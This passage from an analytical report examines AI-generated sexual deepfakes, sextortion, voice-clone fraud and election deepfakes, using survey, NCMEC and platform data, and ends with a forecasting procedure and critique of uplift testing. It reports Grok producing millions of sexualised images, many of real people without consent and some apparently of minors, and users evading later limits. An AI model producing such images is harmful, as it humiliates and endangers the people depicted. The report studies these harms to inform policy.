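In the survey by Wolbers and colleagues, a much higher share of victims, 41%, said the material had been digitally manipulated. The share was 47% among those who had met the perpetrator only online. The difference between 11% in the American study and 41% in this one does not necessarily reflect a rise over time. 71% of the Australian victims had last experienced sextortion more than a year before the mid-2024 survey, so many of their cases came from the same period as the American reports.

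The Australian question was also broader. "Digitally manipulated" could describe a fake nude or a real picture that the criminal had cropped or combined with the victim's name. And only half of the victims had faced a demand for money or something else of financial value.

Still, the survey suggests that nearly two in five victims had never shared intimate material. Sextortion had happened to 25% of the adolescents who had shared such material and to 6% of those who had not, which implies that roughly 85 of the 220 victims had shared none. The perpetrators might have used a fake, a secret recording, a stolen picture or a bluff, though some of these respondents may have shared a picture and not wanted to admit it.

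Only 1,764 of the FBI's 89,129 extortion complaints from 2025 (2%) mention AI, although that category includes extortion without sexual images. Many victims don't explain where the picture came from. If only about a third of the FBI's complainants explained this, as in Thorn and NCMEC's sample, the true share could be closer to 6%.

In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 75 reports from the public of criminals using generative AI in financial sextortion. That is 0.3% of the 23,593 financial sextortion reports it received in those months, but this percentage understates the share of public reports that involved generative AI, because the total also includes companies' reports. If the public made 15% of all the reports, as in Thorn and NCMEC's sample, the share would be about 2%. If the REPORT Act had reduced the public's contribution to 5%, it would be about 6%.

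These estimates put a rough limit on how much of the recent growth AI images can explain. NCMEC received about 14,000 more reports in 2025 than in 2024. AI images could account for the whole increase only if they featured in 28% of the 2025 cases and none of the 2024 cases. If they featured in 2% to 6% of the 2025 cases, they would account for at most about a fifth of the increase, and some of those victims would have received a threat anyway. Criminals may also use AI to write messages or create the false profile, and victims are much less likely to notice AI used in these ways.

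### Scripts, groups and easy payment

AI is unlikely to have caused the original surge in sextortion, which Thorn and NCMEC date to the beginning of 2022. Their figures work out to about 300 sextortion reports a week in the year to August 2022 and 812 a week in the following year. The personalised image models described earlier began to spread only in late 2022, and the cheap fake nudes of 2019 had not set off a similar surge.

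Shared scripts are a better explanation. Thorn and NCMEC found identical threats in four or more separate reports, as if the criminals were copying from the same text. They also cite an investigation by the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies online threats, that found manuals and instructional videos. A script saves beginners from having to work out how to frighten someone into paying.

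Translation software probably extended the scripts' reach before these criminals were using many generated images. Reports linked to Côte d'Ivoire, where French is an official language, included threats in English, Italian, German and several other languages. Some contained an overly literal translation of a French phrase about ruining someone's life.

The reports also suggest that organised groups are involved. Of the reports that NCMEC could link to a country, 47% were connected with Nigeria or Côte d'Ivoire. The United States came next, and smaller numbers were linked to the Philippines, India and elsewhere. West Africa's true share may be higher, because NCMEC sometimes records the victim's location when it doesn't know the criminal's. The groups seem much looser than the Montreal call centres. Coffren describes them as "decentralized, loosely-coordinated" networks.

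Easy payment lets such groups make money from teenagers in other countries. Gift cards and the payment service Cash App each made up about a quarter of the payment methods that victims and criminals mentioned. Gift and prepaid cards, which teenagers can use without a bank account, were the most common method in the FBI's figures for people under 18, at 31%, though those figures cover all online crime.

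But these payment methods existed well before 2022, so they help explain how the crime could spread, but not why it took off when it did. Similarly, Thorn and NCMEC show that criminals were using scripts during the surge, but not when the scripts began to circulate.

### The 1.5 million reports linked to AI

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025. That number often appears alongside the much smaller sextortion figures, so readers could easily conclude that AI is driving the rise in sextortion.

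Most of the reports had nothing to do with sextortion. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI services, which had detected possible child sexual abuse material in AI training data. These reports contained no information that could help the police find an offender or a victim. They suggest abusive images had got into the training data, but not that anyone had used AI to make them.

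About 182,000 reports, roughly 12% of the headline number, concerned offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it. This figure is a better guide to criminal use of AI, but it doesn't measure sextortion, because it includes people who kept the images to themselves and people who altered existing pictures of abuse. The remaining 200,000 or so reports in the headline number fit neither description.

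Not every report involves a separate victim. NCMEC counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated abuse material since 2023, although many others presumably remain unidentified. Classmates using nudify apps are responsible for some of the cases it is tracking.

Growth in reports is also an uncertain measure of growth in abuse. Reports linked to AI rose 64-fold, from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. Coffren told the Senate that this was partly because a few AI companies had started screening for known abuse material. Reports had already risen 1,325% between 2023 and 2024, from fewer than 5,000 in 2023, the first year NCMEC counted them. Axios presents that earlier rise as evidence that criminals are using AI to speed up exploitation. Some of it may reflect more abuse, but reports in a new category can also grow quickly as companies learn to look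 for the material.

### Who can carry it out

Financial sextortion by strangers takes little skill, because a script supplies most of it. Two West African countries account for nearly half of the reports with a known location, so the number of people with a phone and access to an image generator is a poor guide to where the crime comes from. So far it seems to have grown mainly where people share methods and can turn gift cards into cash. Within those networks, the harm can then rise with the number of people who join.

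Low wages, along with organisation, probably help explain why a crime that almost anyone could attempt is so concentrated. A criminal who spends three hours on each attempt and receives $100 from one victim in ten earns a little over $3 an hour. Few Americans with a job would find that attractive, but it may be good money in a poorer country.

Generated images could weaken that concentration. If the main obstacle is persuading someone to send a picture, a convincing fake removes it, and a criminal who is bad at conversation could threaten people who never reply to strangers. Better fakes would add much less if the main obstacle is turning gift cards into cash. A standard question on reporting forms about whether the victim had ever sent the picture could help settle this, since most of the reports in Thorn and NCMEC's sample left it unclear.

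Sextortion by someone the victim knows requires much less organisation. More than a third of the victims in Thorn's survey knew the perpetrator offline. In the Australian survey, 32% of the victims who had met the perpetrator in person said the material had been manipulated. A former boyfriend already knows who the victim's friends are, and if he wants her to come back, he doesn't need to collect a payment. A nudify app could supply the intimate images he lacks, so this kind of sextortion is more likely to grow with the number of people willing to attempt it.

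## What happens when making fakes becomes harder again

If cheap tools increased the number of sexual deepfakes, making fakes more expensive or difficult again should reduce that number. Companies and governments have tried this since early 2025. X put Grok's image tool behind a paywall and then blocked some requests, the best-known deepfake forum closed after losing a supplier, and the United States made publishing a sexual deepfake a federal crime. A paywall might reduce the number of fakes even if the law deters nobody, because it raises the cost of making one rather than the punishment a maker expects.

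### Grok before and after the limits

xAI, which owns X and makes Grok, released Grok's image editing on X in December 2025. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used an analytics company's data to count the images that Grok's account posted. There were 311,762 in the nine days before 31 December. That day Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and in the nine days from then until 8 January Grok posted more than 4.4 million.

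Output rose about 14-fold although Grok was no cheaper to use in January than a few days earlier. Requests to undress people had been growing throughout December, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), so users already knew Grok could do this. Publicity is the most likely cause of the jump. That makes it harder to tell how much the paywall contributed to the later fall, because public attention also fades on its own.

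The most widely quoted estimate, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. The Center then applied that share to the total. It also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because the sample is so large, the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise, ranging from about 19,000 to 28,000.

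The estimate of 3 million depends much more on the definition of "sexualised" than on chance. The Center counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. According to Particle News, it did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or establish whether anyone had consented. The 3 million therefore includes invented people and people who asked for a picture of themselves. The number of sexual deepfakes must be smaller. It is probably still very large, because AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else's post.

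Other estimates for the same weeks vary widely. Conger and colleagues put the share of sexualised images of women at 41% or more. AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of 20,000 images, and the researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot. Comparing Oh's figure with a later one based on the narrowest definition would suggest a large improvement even if nothing had changed.

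On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measures also applied to subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but give no figure. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making as many as before, and nobody else subscribed, total output fell by roughly 78%.

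Using the same measure in both periods, AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from 53% around the new year to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. Combined with a 78% fall in output, that would mean about 96% fewer such images. This figure is only an illustration, since subscribers may have changed their habits and some free users presumably started paying.

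Most of the fall in that share seems to have come before X announced its technical measures. X may have introduced filters before announcing them, or the outcry may already have changed what people asked for. Musk had warned users on 3 January that they would face consequences for making illegal content, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. The figures are good evidence that abuse on X fell sharply, but because so much changed within two weeks, they can't show how much of the fall was due to the paywall.

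### Why the later rate doesn't settle it

Fontana and colleagues' rate of about 3% dates from after both restrictions, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The 53% from December isn't comparable because AI Forensics counted every scantily dressed person, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok supplied it. Under Fontana and colleagues' rule, the December figure would be lower than 53%, perhaps much lower.

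Even a proper earlier rate would not account for volume. If Grok made 500,000 images a day in early January and 50,000 a day in March, and 3% were abusive in both periods, the number of abusive images would have fallen from 15,000 a day to 1,500. Judged by the rate alone, the restrictions would seem to have failed, despite this 90% drop.

Researchers could still recover part of the missing baseline by applying Fontana and colleagues' definition to the 50,000 Grok requests and the 20,000 images that AI Forensics collected. They would also need X's daily totals for both periods.

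The kinds of images that Fontana and colleagues found suggest that some users worked around the limits. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear, the example X gave when it announced its block, while 54.1% involved some other or broader change into a sexualised outfit. Conger and colleagues likewise found in January that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting clothes. However, Fontana and colleagues counted only requests that Grok fulfilled, so the low swimwear figure may just mean that this part of the block worked.

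After the restrictions, Reuters still got non-consensual sexualised images of people from Grok, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). NewsX reports that in April, NBC News found dozens of such images that users had shared on X over the previous month. These findings show that the restrictions didn't block all such images, but the dozens journalists found can't be compared with the millions estimated from a random sample.

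X's restrictions also did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations from these services and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity and was far more explicit than what Grok had posted on X. Nobody outside the company knows how many users moved there in January. Those who did once again had a pause between making an image and publishing it, so the people depicted may have suffered less public humiliation even if just as many fakes were made.

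### The end of MrDeepFakes

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepFakes closed, saying a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently. The timing suggests a connection with the Act, but nobody has confirmed one.

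In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Ribeiro treated the two events as a single shock and measured what happened on three other sites: 4chan's adult request board, a large forum (site A), and an image-sharing site (site B). They withheld the names of sites A and B to avoid sending them visitors.

Cuevas and Ribeiro used synthetic control to separate the effect of the shock from ordinary growth, which a simple before-and-after comparison could not do. For each section that hosted sexual deepfakes, they built a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site, choosing the weights so that the average tracked the deepfake section's weekly activity before the shock. They then used the average to estimate what the section's later activity would have been without the shock. To see how often an equally large break appeared by chance,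 they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as though the shock had hit it.

| Section | Measure | Average weekly difference after the shock | Rank of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
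| Site B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Activity rose in the main deepfake sections of all three sites. The increase was about half of site A's average weekly posts over the study period, a third of 4chan's and a ninth of site B's. The last two rows are compatible with no change.

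The growth included both public figures and private individuals. Site A accepts only subjects who meet one of several tests of fame. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals. Users often described the women as their girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

People leaving MrDeepFakes probably can't account for all of the increase. That site had averaged only about 160 posts a week up to 2023, far fewer than site A alone gained. The comparison is rough, because many posts on MrDeepFakes were finished videos, while a 4chan post can be a single line of text. Still, it suggests that new people were joining or existing users were doing more.

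It is less certain that the shock caused the increase. Site A's activity had begun to pull ahead in mid-March, around a British deadline for websites to assess the risk of illegal content. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and had only just returned when the House voted. With ten sections to compare, it would also rank first by chance one time in ten.

Better AI tools could have produced a similar pattern. If image and video models improved during 2025, deepfake sections would have grown faster than other kinds of pornography even without a new law or a closure. A weighted average of sections that don't depend on AI can't correct for that. The finding that the shock did not suppress activity on these sites is therefore better supported than the finding that it increased activity.

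The study also offers little evidence about cost, because neither the vote nor the closure made a nudify app more expensive or removed a model from anyone's computer. People lost a place to publish, buy and learn, as they had in 2018 when Reddit banned its deepfake forum. MrDeepFakes opened a week after that ban, and Ding and colleagues describe many of the forum's members moving there.

### Pressure on nudify apps

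Action against nudify apps comes closer to making fakes harder to produce, because it targets the companies that made it easy. Ding and colleagues list lawsuits against the apps and letters from American state attorneys general pressing search engines and payment companies to act. They compare the result to whack-a-mole, since another app soon replaces each one that disappears.

Shultz reports in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that links advertising nudify apps on mainstream social platforms increased by more than 2,400% in two years. EU law requires advertisers to state who paid for an advertisement, but Shultz's organisation and Indicator found thousands of Facebook advertisements for these apps with made-up or unverifiable names in that field. In the same week in April 2026 that Indicator published its map of school cases, Meta ran advertisements for a tool that Indicator had already flagged several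 times. X also has this problem beyond Grok. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post that asks readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour or a girl they know without clothes.

Cutting off payments has had mixed results. Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after its card processor withdrew in 2025. The largest cryptocurrency discount mentioned earlier saves about six cents on a 31-cent image, and losing that discount won't deter anyone who wants a fake. But a 14-year-old who has no cryptocurrency might give up on a site that accepts nothing else.

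A company's rules don't make fakes harder to produce unless it enforces them. Civitai bans sexual deepfakes but has sold files designed for making them, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*.

Monthly visits before and after a crackdown are a better measure of whether fewer people are using the apps, which counts of advertisements and sites can't show. The visits need to be added up across all the sites, because a visitor who finds one site closed may open another. Even this total would miss people who run a model at home.

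### What the law changes for a maker

The Take It Down Act punishes publication, so someone who makes a fake and keeps it private faces no new federal legal risk. The act also requires platforms to remove reported images promptly. That requirement took effect in May 2026, well after Cuevas and Ribeiro's data end. Indicator checked 16 services and, by the deadline, had found some way to report a fake on all of them except Apple's App Store.

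Removing a fake quickly shrinks its audience, which should discourage makers who want an audience. It will have less effect on the sites that Cuevas and Ribeiro studied, because Site A appears to ignore removal requests and posts on 4chan usually disappear within days anyway, often before anyone could act on a report.

Some state laws go further. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 of them and found that several make it a crime to create a fake but don't clearly define the creator, who could be the user, the app's operator or the company that trained the model. If courts held operators responsible, the apps might become scarcer. If they held only users responsible, the law wouldn't make much difference unless users expected to be caught.

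The United Kingdom has moved to criminalise creating and sharing sexual deepfakes. In September 2026 its communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. Ofcom has also been investigating X over Grok since January.

The EU has gone furthest towards raising generation cost itself. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. The ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more rules as much as it needs to enforce the ones it has. The legal risk to individual makers still varies between the 27 member states. AI Forensics criticises an EU directive that requires states to criminalise creating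 a sexual deepfake only if the creator then makes it available to many people, a condition that a pupil who shows three friends might not meet.

There is some evidence that laws deter deepfakes. Shultz searched about two dozen deepfake sites for the names of roughly 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies, and found that politicians were less likely to appear if their country had an explicit law against such fakes. The results are preliminary and compare countries rather than one country before and after a law. Makers may also live in a different country from the politician, so a national law could protect politicians only if most makers choose targets from their own country, or if the law affected the sites or the search results.

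### Committed users and casual makers

Forum regulars are the least likely to stop. They already know several tools, have friends who will help, and may enjoy the status they get from making good fakes. They can move to another site in an evening. A teenager who sees an advertisement and wants to make his friends laugh might lose interest if the first site he tries is closed.

Suppose 1,000 casual makers each produce one fake, all of different acquaintances, and ten regulars each produce 100. If an obstacle that takes half an hour to get around stops every casual maker but none of the regulars, the number of fakes halves, the number of makers falls by 99%, and 1,000 people never appear in a fake. But a researcher counting forum posts would find no change, because the casual makers never posted there. Cuevas and Ribeiro's results are equally compatible with a large fall of this kind and with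 no fall at all.

The paywall on X is the nearest thing to a test of how casual users respond when making fakes gets harder. People without verified accounts had made 78% of Grok's images there before the paywall, and made almost none afterwards. The modest subscription fee evidently stopped most of them from using Grok on X, though some may have switched to Grok's website or a nudify app. Some people with only a passing interest still used it. Of the 839 users whom Fontana and colleagues later found making sexualised images, 669 had done so only once.

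Small obstacles may work less well on teenagers in groups, because only one of them has to get past them. If each of eight friends has a 20% chance of getting past an obstacle, the chance that at least one does is 83%, and he can make fakes for the whole group. The obstacle would still prevent most fakes by boys acting alone.

No published study appears to have tested whether such obstacles stop teenagers from making fakes. The research on X and the forums doesn't separate users by age. South Korea's police figures do, but the country tightened its law and policing without making the tools harder to get.

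The EU's ban gives researchers a chance to measure what happens when making fakes becomes harder. They could ask teenagers in several EU countries, and in similar countries without a ban, whether they had made or tried to make a sexual deepfake, then repeat the survey a year later. Nobody collected a baseline for Grok, but a survey early in 2027 could still provide one for the ban if it asked about the previous 12 months, since almost all of that period would fall before the ban.

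## Forecasting misuse

The best-known early warnings about deepfakes were about politicians. Forecasters expected a convincing fake to disrupt an election and gave less thought to the risk to pupils, grandparents and colleagues. Election deepfakes eventually appeared in large numbers, but nobody has shown that one decided a major election.

### Elections from 2018 to 2024

In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet a Manhattan cocktail that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018) reports that the video had to pass two million views before anyone debunked it. Nobody has identified a deepfake that met this condition.

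The following year, researchers told a reporter whose article ran in the Valley News that it was only a matter of time before someone used deepfakes to do maximum damage, perhaps just before a presidential election. The article also mentioned a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that someone had slowed down, without using AI, to make her sound drunk. More than three million people had viewed it.

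Similar warnings preceded the 2020 and 2024 elections. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying it.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared these fears with what happened. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they reviewed every case of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making a similar fake without AI, such as by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

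The most famous deceptive case was the New Hampshire call in President Biden's cloned voice. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the audio took 20 minutes and $1 to make. If cost had been holding people back, others should have copied it quickly, but PolitiFact notes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Regulators fined the consultant behind it $6 million, which may have helped deter imitators.

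Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a wave of political misinformation, so they were partly judging their own prediction. Their cost estimates also apply to one fake at a time. A few hundred dollars will pay for one impersonation of a president, but not for 10,000 different messages to 10,000 voters. WIRED's list also excludes any deception that nobody noticed.

VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the 2024 European elections, and that most of the people who saw them already agreed with them. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found that misinformation used cruder fakes seven times as often as it used AI.

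Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the hard part of political deception is reaching people who are ready to believe it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) argues instead that influencers and political consultants avoid hidden, deceptive uses of AI because these could cost them money in court or damage their reputations. Under either explanation, cheaper fakes alone would change little. But under the second, foreign agents would have less reason to hold back, since they have no local reputation to lose.

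An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 fits that worry. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. AI therefore helped with distribution, the step that Kapoor and Narayanan thought it did not affect. However, the outlets were small or medium-sized, and it is unclear how many people read or believed the stories.

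### The 2026 midterms

The 2026 American midterm elections were a harder test for the sceptics, because campaigns had by then adopted AI tools. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. By 11 October 2026, it had found $137 million of spending on 220 such advertisements (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later total and attributes 90% of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups.

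These sums are mostly what sponsors paid to show the advertisements. The October figures average about $620,000 per advertisement, so a cheaper video model would hardly have changed the total. They also include advertisements that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, so an unknown part of the money was spent on videos that didn't imitate anyone.

*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) describes an advertisement from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which a fake version of his opponent, James Talarico, rewrites the Book of Genesis. The scene was absurd, and a notice 20 seconds in disclosed the use of AI. Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year and won anyway. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) and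 CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) both concluded that such advertisements had not swayed the elections.

Talarico's victory is weak evidence, since he might have won by more without the deepfakes. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports a Utah Valley University study that reached the conclusion in the title. That result is compatible with a small effect on the midterms, because if a deepfake persuades people about as well as ordinary footage, it amounts to one more political advertisement among many. Total advertising spending was more than $10 billion, so AI-generated advertisements made up less than 2% of it.

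The forecasters were right that political deepfakes would become common, but they expected this years too early and have so far been wrong about the effect. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports a concern that voters will start to doubt real material, and experts told CNA that the damage may instead be a loss of trust. They may be right, but nobody can check this prediction until someone specifies how far trust will fall and by when.

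### Forecasts that included private individuals

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted in 2018 that cheaper attacks would reach people who had not previously been worth attacking. This prediction describes school deepfakes well, although it gave no date or number. *'Deep fakes'* (2018), from the Australian broadcaster ABC, called pornography a reliable early sign of where a technology is heading.

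The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, studied the use of synthetic media for fraud and extortion soon after the first documented cases. It judged the financial threat to be low at the time and reported that experts disagreed widely about how much it would grow. For voice cloning, that disagreement still isn't settled.

The election forecasters mostly asked what the technology could do. It would have been more useful to ask who couldn't already make fakes without it. A political campaign or a foreign government could always afford a video editor and an impersonator, so cheap fakes added little for them. They made more difference to people who couldn't afford either, such as a 13-year-old with a grudge.

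### A procedure for forecasting

A forecaster can take account of this by working through five steps for each abuse:

1. Name the harm precisely, including who suffers it and how to count it.
2. Find the limiting step.
3. Ask whether the next fall in generation cost makes that step easier.
4. Estimate how many people are able to commit the abuse and what fraction of them are willing. Together these give the attacker pool.
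5. Forecast the number of cases separately from the number of reports, because people's readiness to report changes.

"More AI disinformation" is too vague to forecast, because it could mean more advertisements, more people deceived or more votes changed. In 2026 the number of advertisements grew enormously, but there was no sign that the number of changed votes also grew.

Forecasters can look for the limiting step in misuse by checking how often people succeed once the tool is almost free, what attackers did before it existed, and how much that cost them.

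### Illustrative case: a fake that already costs cents

The numbers in this example are invented. A country has a million pupils, and 40% of them know of a nudify app and can open it. If it were free, 2% of those pupils, or 8,000, would use it on a classmate. The app charges ten cents a picture, which puts off one in 100 of them and leaves 7,920 who would still use it.

The price then falls from ten cents to one cent and deters only one in 1,000 would-be makers. The number of makers rises by less than 1%, from 7,920 to 7,992.

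Now suppose the price stays at ten cents but a popular social network adds the same function, so 60% of pupils know of it and can use it. If the newcomers are as willing as the others, the number of makers rises by half, to 11,880. That increase is 55 times the one from the price cut. The newcomers might be less willing, since pupils who badly wanted such an app had probably already found one. If only 1% of them were willing, the number of makers would rise by a quarter, still far more than the price cut produced.

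The number of reports could grow much faster than the number of makers. If each maker depicts one classmate and 5% of those depicted report it, there are 396 reports before the change. If publicity around the new function also doubles the share who report, there would be 1,188 reports afterward, three times as many, although the number of makers rose by only half. A forecaster who treated reports as cases would conclude that the abuse had tripled.

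For this kind of abuse, the events to watch for are therefore a new feature in a popular product, a celebrity showing it off, or an advertising campaign. The jump in Grok's output around New Year 2026, for example, followed publicity rather than a price cut.

### Illustrative case: fifty fraud crews

This example is also invented, although its sums roughly match those in the Montreal case. Fifty crews run family-emergency phone scams. Each has callers, couriers and someone who can launder cash, and each completes 600 thefts a year at an average of $10,000. Together they steal $300 million a year from 30,000 people.

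Each crew makes 20 calls for every theft, or 12,000 a year, and a voice clone costs $20 a call. If the price of a clone falls to two cents, each crew saves almost $240,000 a year, about 4% of what it steals. The saving doesn't increase the number of couriers or of people who can run a crew, so a year later there are still about 50 crews, and they still rob about 30,000 people. Further price cuts save them almost nothing, because two cents is already close to zero.

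Suppose someone then sells software that finds families, holds the conversation and collects small payments, so an operator no longer needs a crew. 5,000 people start using it. They are worse at fraud than the crews and steal less from each victim, averaging $500 per theft. If each completes 100 thefts a year, together they steal $250 million a year from 500,000 people.

The number of victims has risen almost 18-fold, while the total stolen has risen by about 83%. Forecasters who extended the flat trend of the previous years would have missed both increases. A forecaster who tracked only the price of voice cloning would have predicted a surge too early and might have stopped looking before it happened.

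If the 50 crews used software to replace only their callers, they would save money, but the number of thefts would still depend on the couriers.

### What this means for testing AI models

AI developers often test whether a model makes an attacker more dangerous by having one group attempt a harmful task with the model and another attempt it without. The difference in their results is called "uplift". This test suits catastrophes that a single capable attacker could cause, but it gives false reassurance about sexual deepfakes. A skilled forger could already make a convincing fake and so gains almost nothing from the model. Yet if the developer puts the model in an app with 100 million users, and one user in 10,000 makes a fake of an acquaintance each year, about 10,000 people are harmed in that year.

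Developers could come closer to measuring this by giving untrained people the finished product and photographs of consenting adults, then recording how often they got a harmful image and how long it took. They would also have to consider how many people use the product and whether it publishes images automatically, because the same image model can be far more harmful inside a social network than on an obscure website.

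Counting misuse has the opposite weakness. If a company found 10,000 accounts making fake nudes and one preparing a theft like the $25 million one at Arup, the thief would be about 0.01% of the accounts. Ranking abuses by the number of accounts would put fraud against companies last. If such a theft happened once every five years on average, about four years in five would pass without one, so the fraud might not appear in the ranking at all.

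A risk assessment needs to measure both what large numbers of beginners do and what a few capable people could do with the model's help. Combining the two into a single score would hide the difference between them.

### How official reports handle the problem

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI risks of every kind. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the report, scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited. Influence operations that use AI have occurred but are not yet widespread. This contrast fits the record since 2018 much better than the early forecasts did.

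The report is less helpful in explaining why the harms differ. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* quotes its finding that accessible tools have "substantially lowered the barrier to creating harmful synthetic content at scale". This is true of both fake nudes and cloned voices, but the consequences for schools and for fraud are very different. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report discusses fraud, extortion and intimate imagery together, and notes that personalised sexual deepfakes disproportionately target women and girls.

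Police bodies mostly count complaints and money lost. Investment fraud therefore weighs heavily in the FBI's first AI figures, while a fake nude that nobody used to demand payment barely registers. It is also hard to tell from these figures how many attackers there were. South Korean police publish the number and ages of suspects, which is closer to what a forecaster needs.

AI companies' misuse reports often describe operations that their investigators found and stopped, like the Iranian one. These cases are good evidence of what an organised group can do with a model, but a poor guide to what ordinary customers do, because they leave out people like a pupil who makes one fake. Companies could fill this gap by publishing how many accounts asked for a sexual image of a real person, how many got one, and how many users they had in total. Outside researchers had to estimate these numbers for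 Grok from public posts.

### Willingness, defences and news coverage

The fraction of people who are willing is the hardest number to estimate. Surveys count people who say they have made a sexual deepfake, which misses those who would make one if it became easier, and some people lie. In the pupils example, a range of 0.5% to 5% would give about 2,000 to 20,000 makers. Predictions of growth are less sensitive to this error. If 60% of pupils can use the app instead of 40%, the number of makers rises by half at either end of the range, as long as the newcomers are equally willing. But pupils can become more or less willing because of their friends or the law, and then the growth forecast will be wrong too.

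People also adapt their defences. A bank can delay payments, a family can agree to ring back, and a shop can limit gift cards. Any of these can limit misuse again after software has removed an earlier limit, so a forecast should specify which defences it assumes. Automatic detection is still weak, at least in chatbots. According to Ahmed, researchers at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had made the material themselves.

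Another problem is that lists of AI incidents depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, uses news articles as its reports, including ABC's 2018 article. Even the Wesleyan Media Project finds some of the advertisements it counts through media coverage, and it warns that its totals are too low (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026).

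Journalists will nearly always cover a deepfake of a Senate candidate, but they may never hear about a fake of a pupil. They also lose interest as cases become common and may not report the fiftieth school case in a region, so a list based on press reports could shrink while the abuse grows. Repeated surveys are the best correction, although they are too small to detect rare crimes such as the theft at Arup.

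### Dated indicators

The procedure needs predictions that could turn out wrong, because anyone can explain a trend afterwards. The thresholds in the table are judgements, set well outside the ordinary variation of recent years. The publication dates are estimates based on earlier releases.

| Date | Evidence | Result that fits the procedure | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
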